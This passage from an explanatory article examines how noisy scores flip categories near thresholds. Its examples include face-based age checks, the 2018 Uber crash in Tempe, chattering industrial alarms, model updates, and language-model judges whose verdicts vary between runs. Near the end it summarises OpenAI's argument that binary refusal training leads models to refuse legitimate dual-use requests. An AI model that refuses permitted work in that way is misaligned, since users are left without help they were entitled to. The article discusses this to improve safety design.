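| 14 | 0.3% | 34% | 66% | 2% |
| 16 | 2% | 63% | 34% | 12% |
| 17½ | 8% | 76% | 16% | 27% |
| 18½ | 16% | 76% | 8% | 42% |
| 20 | 34% | 63% | 2% | 66% |
| 25 | 95% | 5% | Under 0.1% | 99% |

With a single threshold at 18, the 17-and-a-half-year-old would pass 42% of the time. The buffer zone cuts this to 8% if the errors are centred on zero, but only to 27% if the software overestimates by two years. A company should therefore measure and remove the systematic error before choosing the width of the zone.

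A service that rejects everyone below the lower edge turns away 8% of people aged 18 and a half without giving them a chance to prove their age. It could instead send everyone it does not accept to the second check, but it would then ask many children for documents they do not have.

Software companies mostly leave these choices to their customers. Six companies in the trial let customers set their own buffer zone, and seven could pass uncertain cases to an identity check. But few gave clear advice on how wide the zone should be. Some customers did not know how to choose the settings, and some systems returned only yes or no, without showing how uncertain the answer was.

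### After the age limit took effect

Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect on 10 December 2025. Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids* reports on a survey by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The share of children under 16 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in the first three months. Just over half of children said their account had stayed active because nobody had asked them to prove their age. The survey is part of a two-year study of more than 4,000 children and families, according to eSafety.

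*Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that testers also opened 50 new accounts with a declared age of 16, and nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof. A declared age of 16 is right at the limit, so a platform with a buffer zone should have checked further. The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban* reports that in October 2026 the communications minister expected court action against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

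These results mainly show what happens when platforms skip the check, so they don't measure how well buffer zones work. There is less evidence on what happened when platforms did estimate ages. Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules, says eSafety* quotes the regulator as saying that face estimation works well for people far from the threshold but makes more errors near 16. Some platforms still invited children who had declared an age of 14 or 15 to try it. The regulator said these platforms would have known that many of the children would wrongly get a result of 16 or over. That fits the trial, in which more than half of the tests on 14- and 15-year-olds gave that result.

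### Two thresholds in place of one

A buffer zone replaces one threshold with two, and small errors can still move people across either of them. Under the rule above, a woman with an estimated age of 20.9 has to find her passport while one with an estimate of 21.1 walks in. (Some systems use two thresholds for another purpose, called *hysteresis*, which keeps a category from switching back and forth.)

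The usual reply is that an error at the edge of a zone does less harm, because it leads to an unnecessary or missed check instead of directly reversing the category. The clinic's figures support this. With a £40 test, a flip costs £8 per point at the lower edge and £2 per point at the upper edge, compared with £10 per point at the single threshold.

But these two amounts add up to the original £10. If patients were spread evenly across the scores, random noise would cost the clinic as much in total as before. In practice it might cost more, because many patients have scores near 5%. The zone saves money because the test provides new information, and that saving can far exceed the cost of noise. A clinic that only wants to reduce flips would do better to improve its measurements.

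### Who has to prove more

People near the age limit need the second check most often, and many of them will struggle to pass it. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F Successive Validation* (2025) covers checks made in sequence, for example a face estimate followed by an identity document. It notes that young people near a limit, recent migrants and some First Nations people may have no formal identification. Each further check can collect more personal data, which a company may keep or use for something else.

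Without a second check, however, eligible people may be refused, and the 14% of 16-year-olds whom the software judged too young would have no way to gain access. A sequence of checks can also accept several kinds of evidence, so someone without a passport may still pass. But the Age Check Certification Scheme warns that some services may come to use the second check routinely, which would remove the main privacy advantage of estimating age from a face.

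People well over 21 are more likely to need a second check if they belong to a group with larger errors. In the trial, the average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years for those with the darkest. The Age Check Certification Scheme considers this acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline on discrimination, because no group's error was more than 25% above or 20% below the average of the groups. But the average error was still 18% larger for people with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. If σ is also 18% larger, the share of 25-year-olds who need a second check under the 21-and-15 rule rises from 5% to 9%, and the share of 17-and-a-half-year-olds who pass without one rises from 8% to 12%.

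Grouping results by skin tone may also hide differences between ethnic groups. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian analysed the trial's raw data and found larger errors for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background. The trial's director, Tony Allen, welcomed the analysis and replied that his team had helped the journalists understand the data and had never set out to report everything it could show. The trial report states that its samples of some groups were too small, so its finding of no significant disadvantage for First Nations users is weak reassurance.

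A wider zone for everyone would admit fewer minors from the groups with larger errors, but it would also mean more checks for all adults near the limit. Setting a different width for each group would spread the errors more evenly, but the software would first have to infer each visitor's ethnicity from her face. Better training data would help without either drawback.

### Second checks that repeat the first

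A buffer zone can do more harm than good if the second check is weak. Under the 21-and-15 rule, with errors centred on zero, 76% of 17-and-a-half-year-olds go to the second check. If it wrongly accepts 5% of them, 12% get in overall. If it wrongly accepts half, 46% get in, which is more than the 42% who would pass a single threshold at 18.

Another photograph is an especially poor second check, because the software tends to make the same mistake about the same face. Allowing many attempts makes the problem worse. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) found that some platforms let children under 16 repeat the same check until they got a result of 16 or over. FBC News' *Jury out on child ban compliance by social media giants* reported that one platform had allowed users an average of 24 face checks a day, but later stopped doing so.

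Suppose the software's age estimates for a particular 14-year-old average 15.5 and vary between photographs with a standard deviation of half a year. A single attempt has a 16% chance of producing an estimate of 16 or over. If the variations are independent, the chance that at least one of 24 attempts does so is 98%. For a child whose estimates average 15, the chance is 2% on a single attempt and 42% over 24 attempts.

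If the platform averaged the 24 estimates instead of accepting the highest one, both children would almost certainly fail. But if the software consistently estimates a 14-year-old's age as 17, he will pass no matter how many pictures are averaged, and only a different kind of evidence can correct the mistake.

The draft international standard used in the trial requires the methods in a sequence to be independent of one another. An identity document meets this requirement better than a second photograph, since its date of birth doesn't depend on how old the person looks. A document check can still fail if a child borrows an older brother's document and nobody compares the child's face with the photo.

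No one knows how often such failures happen in practice. The Age Check Certification Scheme says many systems do not rely on a face estimate within two years of the threshold. If errors are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, someone just under 18 would still skip the second check 21% of the time. The trial tested face estimation and document checks separately but never ran a complete sequence. It assessed the sequences using company documents, interviews and simulated user journeys, so it did not measure how many minors would get through both stages or how many adults would give up partway.

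## Categories that switch back and forth over time

Many systems score the same case repeatedly. A hospital monitor may score a patient every minute, and a self-driving car scores each nearby object several times a second. If the true score stays near the threshold, noise moves the measured score back and forth across it, and the category keeps switching.

Let *p* be the chance that a single score falls on the wrong side of the threshold. If the errors in successive scores are independent, two successive scores fall on different sides with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For a patient whose true score is one σ from the threshold, *p* is 16%, so the category switches after about 27% of scores. At one score a minute, it switches about 16 times an hour. At 2σ, it still switches nearly three times an hour. However, successive errors are often similar, because a problem such as a loose sensor persists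 from one score to the next. Switches are then rarer, but each wrong category lasts longer.

The harm depends on what the next component does when the category changes. An alarm may sound again, or a program may open a second case for the same patient. In a fatal 2018 crash, a self-driving car's software discarded an object's past positions each time it reclassified the object.

### The crash in Tempe

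On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the vehicle's data.

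The software classed objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other". To predict an object's path, it combined the object's previous positions with a typical goal for its category. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
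|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
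| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The woman was walking across the lanes, which the software could detect only by comparing her positions over time. It erased those positions each time it changed her category. At 4.2 and 2.6 seconds, the software had just reclassified her and predicted that she would stay where she was. Moments later it had a few positions again, but it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would. Under both predictions, she would stay out of the car's way.

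The software also never classed her as a pedestrian, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. If the software had consistently classed her as a vehicle, it would have kept her past positions but still assigned her the wrong goal. NTSB did not publish the scores behind the categories, so we can't tell whether they stayed near a threshold or changed substantially as the car approached.

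When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. The software then only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was designed not to brake hard when the permitted braking could not prevent a collision.

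The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. The board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Separately, it criticised Uber for disabling Volvo's own emergency braking in self-driving mode without fully replacing it. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

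After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its category changes. This adds no delay and works even if the categories keep switching. Uber also replayed the crash data through a version from September 2018. According to the company, the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have begun braking more than four seconds before it. But that version contained many other changes, so the replay does not show how much keeping past positions helped.

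### Four ways to steady a category

Sometimes the switching itself has to stop, for example because each switch sounds an alarm. *Hysteresis* uses one threshold to enter a category and a different one to leave it. Suppose a hospital monitor normally reports "high risk" at a score of 50 or more. With hysteresis, it might change to "high risk" only at 53 or more and back to "low risk" only below 47. Between those scores, it keeps its current category. The table applies both rules to ten invented scores.

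| Minute | Score | One threshold at 50 | Two thresholds, 53 and 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | Low | Low |
| 2 | 51 | High | Low |
| 3 | 48 | Low | Low |
| 4 | 52 | High | Low |
| 5 | 49 | Low | Low |
| 6 | 53 | High | High |
| 7 | 51 | High | High |
| 8 | 49 | Low | High |
| 9 | 54 | High | High |
| 10 | 56 | High | High |
| **Switches** | | **7** | **1** |

Using two thresholds instead of one reduces the number of switches from seven to one but delays the first "high" by four minutes. It also makes the category depend on earlier scores. A score of 49 is "low" in minute 5 and "high" in minute 8, so two patients with the same score can be in different categories. If a patient's score rose to 52 and stayed there, the monitor would never report "high".

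Another remedy is a minimum time, under which the category changes only after several scores in a row fall on the other side of the threshold. Averaging compares the mean of recent scores with the threshold. Majority voting assigns a category to each recent score and reports the most common one. These rules give the following results for the same ten scores.

| Rule | Switches | First "high" |
|---|---|---|
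| One threshold at 50 | 7 | Minute 2 |
| High from 53, low again below 47 | 1 | Minute 6 |
| High from 50, low again below 47 | 1 | Minute 2 |
| Two scores in a row on the other side | 1 | Minute 7 |
| Average of the last three scores | 3 | Minute 4 |
| Average of the last five scores | 1 | Minute 6 |
| Majority of the last three categories | 3 | Minute 4 |
| Majority of the last five categories | 1 | Minute 6 |

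(Early on, the averages and votes use whatever scores exist, and a tied vote leaves the category unchanged.)

Averaging uses more of the information in the scores than voting does. If the true score is one σ from the threshold and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average of five scores is on the wrong side 1.3% of the time, and a majority of five is on the wrong side 3.1% of the time. But one extreme score can distort an average. Four scores of 46 and a faulty 100 average 56.8, which triggers a false "high", while the majority vote is still "low". Neither method removes an error that all the scores share.

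### Dead bands and delays in industrial alarms

Chemical plants and power stations have dealt with this problem for decades. Their operators use the term *chattering* for an alarm that rapidly turns on and off. Wang and Chen's *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation* cites a rule of thumb from the US industry standard ISA-18.2, which counts alarms that repeat more than three times a minute as the worst cases. According to Musa's *Why should I use an alarm deadband*, repeating alarms may account for around half of all alarms operators receive. Operators have to silence each one and may begin to ignore them. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) therefore sets a target of less than one chattering or briefly sounding alarm.

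The usual first remedy is a *dead band*, the industrial name for hysteresis in an alarm. EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, defines it as raising the alarm at one level and clearing it at another. Usually the alarm still sounds at its original threshold and only the clearing level changes, as in the table's rule that starts at 50 and ends below 47. That rule reported "high" as early as the single threshold did, but the alarm may stay on after the danger has passed.

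The dead band should be slightly wider than the noise. In an example from ISA Interchange, the blog of the society that publishes ISA-18.2, a pressure signal has noise of just under 2%, and the blog recommends a dead band of 2%. A dead band of 1% would probably leave the alarm chattering, while one of 10% would keep it on until the pressure had fallen all the way back to normal. As a starting value, Musa quotes an EEMUA recommendation of 2% for liquid levels, while Octave's *Taming the wild alarm system* suggests about 5%. Both sources advise adjusting the value to the signal.

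Even a wide band does not eliminate switches. With two thresholds 4σ apart and independent errors, the category still switches about once every 44 scores when the true score is midway between the thresholds, which is more than once an hour at one score a minute.

Plants also use time delays. Dunn and Sands's *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems* distinguishes an *on-delay*, which postpones the alarm, from an *off-delay*, which postpones its return to normal. A 60-second off-delay turns a cluster of chattering alarms into one long alarm without delaying the first warning. An on-delay suppresses brief false alarms but also delays real ones. Hexagon's *Shut up fixing chattering and fleeting alarms* advises great care with on-delays of more than 30 seconds to a minute, even for low-priority alarms. If a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, an off-delay is usually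 the better choice.

Wang and Chen analyse a timer that requires *m* consecutive readings on the other side of the threshold before the alarm turns on or off. At a power station in Shandong, an alarm that turned on when temperature readings from 54 sensors differed by more than eight degrees did so 1,117 times in 24 hours. Every alarm lasted less than six seconds, so a timer of six one-second readings would have prevented them all.

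The timer can delay a real alarm by much more than *m* readings, because a single reading on the wrong side restarts the count. If each reading during a real fault has a probability *q* of falling on the wrong side, and the errors are independent, the average wait is

(1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*) / (*q* · (1 − *q*)^*m*)

| Readings on the wrong side during a real fault | Average wait with *m* = 6 | Average wait with *m* = 20 |
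|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 10% | 9 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 20% | 14 seconds | 429 seconds |

When 20% of readings fall on the wrong side of the threshold, a 20-second timer takes about seven minutes to report a fault. Long timers are least suitable for borderline cases, even though those cases switch most often.

A timer designed for random noise may also fail when the quantity really rises and falls. In another case at the same power station, the water level in a heater swung above and below its threshold and caused 244 alarms in a day. Only 101 of the gaps between alarms were shorter than 20 seconds. A longer timer would merge more of these alarms, but the water level would still swing. The alarms had gone on for more than six months, so finding the cause would probably have been more useful than hiding them.

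### When a new model version changes the category

Replacing the model can also change a case's category, even if the case and its data stay the same. An organisation can measure this by running both versions on the same cases with known outcomes and counting the four possible results. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 870 | 30 |
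| **Old version wrong** | 60 | 40 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but 30 patients who previously had the right category now have the wrong one. Researchers call these cases *negative flips*. The rise in accuracy reflects only the difference between the 60 corrected cases and the 30 negative flips, so the same two accuracies could have occurred with anywhere from 0 to 70 negative flips. The total share of cases that change category, here 9%, is often called *churn*.

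Much of this churn can come from small score differences between versions, caused by retraining on a different sample of patients or sometimes just from a different random starting point. The formula for random input errors also applies to these differences. If each one-point range of scores near the threshold contains 2% of patients, and the differences between the two versions' scores have a standard deviation of three points, about 5% of patients change category.

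An update can raise accuracy and still increase harm. Suppose the 60 corrected cases in the example were unnecessary referrals and the 30 negative flips are missed diseases. At the clinic's costs of £200 per unnecessary referral and £800 per missed disease, the corrections save £12,000, but the new mistakes cost £24,000.

The 2026 recalibration of Laya, described earlier, involved a similar trade-off. Wrong answers became rarer, but correct answers also fell, from about 28.6% of all items to 27.3%. If both tests used the same items, at least about 1% of them were answered correctly before the recalibration but not after.

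Developers can reduce negative flips during training by adding a penalty when the new model's score moves away from the old one's. They should apply it mainly to cases that the old model got right, because otherwise the new model also copies the old one's mistakes. A heavy penalty can still prevent useful changes. Averaging several separately trained models makes the scores less dependent on any one training run, but the organisation has to run all of them.

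Hysteresis can also be used between versions. A clinic could keep a patient's old category unless the new score is at least two points past the threshold. This prevents many trivial changes, but a new patient and a returning patient with the same score may then get different categories. It is also a poor choice when the old scores were badly wrong. In the calibration example, the 500 patients whose risk was 30% instead of 18% should all change category at once.

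A release rule can set a maximum rate of negative flips, both overall and for serious mistakes, and require the new version to pass a fixed set of critical cases. These tests need enough cases to be informative. Thirty negative flips among 1,000 patients give a 95% interval of about 2% to 4%, which is not enough to establish that the rate is below 2%. If none of 300 critical cases goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be about 1%.

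Replaying a known failure, as Uber did with the Tempe data, can show whether an update fixes that failure but not whether it causes others. Uber restricted its first tests on public roads after the crash to a one-mile loop and 25 miles an hour. The company told the NTSB that removing the one-second braking delay, together with its other changes, had not increased false alarms at those speeds. That result does not show how often the updated software would brake unnecessarily at 45 miles an hour, which the earlier Tempe tests had allowed.

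## Language models that give verdicts without a visible threshold

In every system described so far, somebody could look up a score and compare it with a threshold. A teacher who pastes an essay into ChatGPT and asks "pass or fail?" gets a category but no score or threshold. ChatGPT runs on a *language model*, software that writes text one word at a time. People also use language models to moderate posts and to decide which messages are urgent. These verdicts can also flip, but the boundary is harder to find because nobody has set one.

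### Where the verdict comes from

At each step, the model computes a probability for every word that could come next. Suppose that for this essay it gives "pass" a probability of 65% and "fail" 35%. The program then picks one of the two words at random, using those probabilities. If the teacher keeps asking the same question about the same essay, it passes about 13 times in 20.

A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the draw is. If *p* is the probability of "pass", *T* is the temperature and "fail" is the only other answer, the chance of drawing "pass" is

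*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*))

For this essay, the chance of a "pass" is 65% at a temperature of 1, 78% at 0.5 and 96% at 0.2. At zero, the program always takes the more probable word, so the model works like a classifier with a threshold of 50%. Nobody chose that threshold by weighing the harm of wrongly failing a student against the harm of wrongly passing one. A 65% probability for the word "pass" also doesn't mean that 65% of such essays deserve to pass.

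The instructions change *p*. If the teacher adds "fail only essays that are clearly below standard", the probability of "pass" will usually rise. This has the same effect as lowering a threshold, except that she can't tell how far she has lowered it.

Many models write an explanation before the verdict, and the program draws each word of it in the same way. The explanation may focus on the essay's argument in one run and on its spelling in another, and it usually determines the verdict. However, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation.

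A dedicated moderation classifier gives each post a probability of being harmful, and the company that uses it sets the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a classifier that gives only a label with one that reasons first. The label-only classifier had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which a simple correction reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning classifier gave probabilities of practically 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, so moving the threshold from 50% to 90% would change almost none of its verdicts. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless content, the reasoning classifier kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

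Even classifiers with an adjustable threshold can report misleading probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate moderation classifiers it tested, but their probabilities were less reliable than those of the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), but it was still almost nine percentage points. The paper also counts wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, which a buffer zone around the threshold would not catch.

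### Three ways to find out how close a verdict is to changing

The quickest way to tell how close a model is to changing its verdict is to read the probabilities of the answer words. A single run is enough to show that a model is split 51% to 49% between "pass" and "fail". But *CorrectGuard* (2026) notes that the standard interfaces to language models generally do not reveal the probabilities of every possible answer. And if the model writes an explanation before its verdict, the probabilities show only how firmly that explanation leads to "pass", when another explanation might have led to "fail".

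Running the model many times takes the explanations into account. Suppose the teacher submits the essay 20 times and gets 13 passes and 7 fails. She estimates a 65% chance of a pass, and the interval formula used earlier for calibration gives a range from 44% to 86%. That range includes 50%, so 20 runs are too few to establish which verdict is more common. A model that gave each verdict half the time would produce a split at least this uneven 26% of the time.

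The chance that one more run disagrees with the majority is about 35%. Two of the teacher's 20 runs picked at random disagree 48% of the time, because 91 of the 190 possible pairs consist of a pass and a fail. Researchers call both figures a "flip rate", so results from different papers are often not comparable.

Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the verdict steadier. If the true chance of a pass is 65%, a majority of three runs gives "pass" 72% of the time and a majority of 11 gives it 85%. Reaching 95% takes about 29 runs. Yagubyan (2026) measured this in *The Coin Flip Judge?* with two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each of 29 tasks, each model compared the same two answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of runs disagreed with the majority, and it took 11 runs for a vote to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. These figures are probably high for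 ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality.

The remaining method is to reword the instructions or the text without changing the meaning, which can reveal fragility that repeated runs miss. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) asked 15 models to choose the better of two answers, then swapped their order. On one set of tasks, individual runs of a small model, Qwen 3 8B, agreed with its majority verdict 98.7% of the time, but swapping the order changed 36.7% of its verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 was about equally consistent between runs, and swapping the order changed only 2.2% of its verdicts.

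Earlier messages in a conversation can also change a model's verdict. *AMEL* (2026) describes five ambiguous moderation cases in which GPT-4.1 Nano answered "no" all ten times when asked in isolation, but could switch to "yes" after a series of other "no" answers. These cases were chosen because the effect was especially large, and the average effect across the paper's 12 models was small.

When a verdict changes after the instructions are reworded, the cause may be chance. Yagubyan found that switching to an equivalent set of instructions changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested, with 20 runs for each version. But a 13 to 7 majority can easily reverse in another 20 runs with the same wording. The teacher should run each version several times and check whether the verdict changes more between versions than within them.

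She should also check that the new wording means the same as the original. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) rewrote parts of 285 records of failed tasks and asked GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 to identify the step where each task went wrong. In a check of 60 rewrites, 56 were rated equivalent in meaning and the other four slightly different. Up to 16% of the 285 answers changed in each test, but about as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so accuracy hardly changed.

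### Stable verdicts can be wrong

The 13 to 7 split measures how often the model passes this essay. It does not mean the essay has a 65% chance of deserving to pass, and even if all 20 runs agreed, they could all be wrong. If the essay should fail, a single run is wrong 65% of the time and a majority vote of 11 runs is wrong 85% of the time. To estimate the chance that an essay with a 13 to 7 split deserves to pass, the teacher would have to collect many essays with similar splits and count how many of them experienced teachers would pass.

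Repeated runs may also be far from independent. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) asked moderation models three times about posts containing slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Three of the models gave essentially the same written reasons every time. Such agreement shows that the model is decisive, but the repeats add no evidence beyond the first run.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 60 physics essays six times at temperature zero. The correlation between its own rankings was about 0.85, where 1 means the same order every time. Its correlation with the human ranking was only about 0.1, which is close to no relationship.

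A model can also rank essays sensibly but grade them all too harshly. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. The models' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but on a scale from 0 to 1,000, their averages ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. These differences are systematic errors, so averaging more runs does not remove them.

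Such an error can move many students across a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Sunkavalli then corrected its scores by their average difference from human scores on 100 essays. Wrong fails dropped to 10%, but 16% of the essays now passed wrongly, so about a quarter of the verdicts still disagreed with the human scores. This part of the study was exploratory, and the human scores came from online practice platforms whose graders also make mistakes.

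Replacing a model can have the same effect as moving the pass mark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. Sunkavalli calculates that regrading a fixed set of 20 essays after each update would usually detect four of the five version changes studied, while detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays. All 12 models predate the current generation, but the check works for any model.

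### How often verdicts change

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had two current models each grade the same 52 AI-written follow-ups to scientific papers four times. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) also used current models and had each final project graded three times. Two studies used mostly older models. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether replies to online posts were persuasive, and in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), four OpenAI models graded programming homework from 23 students. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models compare pairs of answers ten times each. The table shows how often every run gave the same result.

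| Model | Result | Runs | Same result every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Overall grade of a research paper | 4 | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Overall grade of a research paper | 4 | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Percentage score for a project | 3 | 33% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Percentage score for a project | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Persuasive or not | 3 | 89.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Persuasive or not | 3 | 58.5% |
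| GPT-4.1 | Homework score | 5 | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 | Homework score | 5 | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Better of two answers | 10 | 87.5% |

The rows are not a ranking, because more runs give a result more chances to change, and a percentage score can change without changing the category. For first drafts of the data science projects, three scores from the same grader differed by six percentage points on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 3.5 points. A project whose scores average 3.5 points above the pass mark would then fail about one time in six, while one averaging 15 points above it would almost never fail.

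The homework study attributes GPT-5's poor result to temperature, because GPT-4.1 could run at 0 and GPT-5 only at 1. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways. A temperature of 0 also did not make verdicts fully repeatable in Ayyagari's study, which used fixed model versions. Two runs on the same 5,000 comparisons disagreed about 5% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ayyagari suspects tiny rounding differences that depend on how the servers group requests, but did not test this.

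As with blood pressure, the changes are concentrated in a minority of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of those comparisons, and within that 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. When Ayyagari used the verdicts to rank ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top five were the same in every run because the individual changes averaged out. Averaging does not help an individual student whose essay is near the boundary.

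Long checklists can make an overall verdict less stable than its parts. Claude Opus 5.5 gave identical answers in all four runs to 93% to 95% of individual checklist questions, compared with 88% to 90% for GPT-6 Astra. But a paper passed only if it met every condition, so one changed answer could reverse the result. If a paper has a 98% chance of meeting each of 20 conditions in any one run, and the answers are independent, it has only a 67% chance of passing. Lee and colleagues suggest that more of GPT-6 Astra's changes concerned papers that would have failed anyway.

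They also compared the automated grading with scientists' opinions. The grading matched all 41 judgements about whether a paper had met its goal, but only about two thirds of the criticisms of quality and impact that the checklist covered. None of the 135 papers in the study met every condition, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the grader would recognise a good paper.

Moderation verdicts look more stable when most posts are easy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models increasingly detailed versions of a content policy. On randomly chosen posts, 95% of one model's verdicts and 96% of the other's stayed the same across all versions. Most random posts are probably far from the boundary, so these figures are weak evidence of stability on difficult posts. In contrast, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*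 (2026) found that describing the grader as a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator" was associated with a higher share of answers rated harmful. The paper has no human verdicts for comparison, so it can't show which description gave better results.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The teacher could also ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. The model writes this number word by word, just as it writes the verdict, so the number might not match the probability of "pass" or the share of runs that agree. For the essay with the 13 to 7 split, the model could write "95% sure" every time.

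The number is still useful if it is calibrated, which the teacher can check on cases with known answers. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this for 15 leading models using the *Brier score*, the average of

(*c* − *y*)²

where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer costs 0.90 at a stated confidence of 95% but only 0.36 at 60%, and a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy even did worse than a baseline that combines random answers with calibrated confidence.

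The confidence that small models report is especially uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with three to nine billion parameters give nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities of the words they write separate right answers from wrong ones much better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found an internal signal that predicts a model's accuracy well, but the stated confidence depends on a different signal that is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the first signal greatly improved calibration, but this requires access to the model's internals, which a teacher using ChatGPT doesn't have.

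Stated confidence can also flip. In the homework study, 7.9% of GPT-5's confidence labels and 9.7% of GPT-5-mini's changed between runs. If a school sends only low-confidence grades to a teacher, chance will partly determine which students get a human check.

### Between refusing and answering

A language model also has a threshold for refusing requests. If developers train it either to comply fully or to refuse, two similar requests on opposite sides of that threshold get completely different responses.

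*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) sets out OpenAI's case against this design. The paper argues that training on refusals makes the model judge the user's apparent intent, which is often unclear from the request. Many questions about biology or computer security have both legitimate and harmful uses. A general answer may be safe when a detailed one is not, so a model that can only comply or refuse will be either unhelpful or dangerous. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to judge the safety of its own answer. The model can answer fully, give general information without the risky details, or decline and suggest an alternative.

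During training, each response receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* · *s*. The table gives invented scores for three responses to the same request.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| General information | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refusal without explanation | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

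An error of 0.05 in the first safety score changes that reward only slightly, and general information still has the highest reward. A boundary remains, because full details would have the highest reward if their safety score were above 0.6. But a legitimate user loses less when the answer switches from full details to general information than when it switches to a refusal.

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the model trained with the new method gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe answers otherwise. On malicious requests, its safe responses scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because they offered warnings and alternatives instead of a bare refusal. Its unsafe answers also tended to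 be less harmful.

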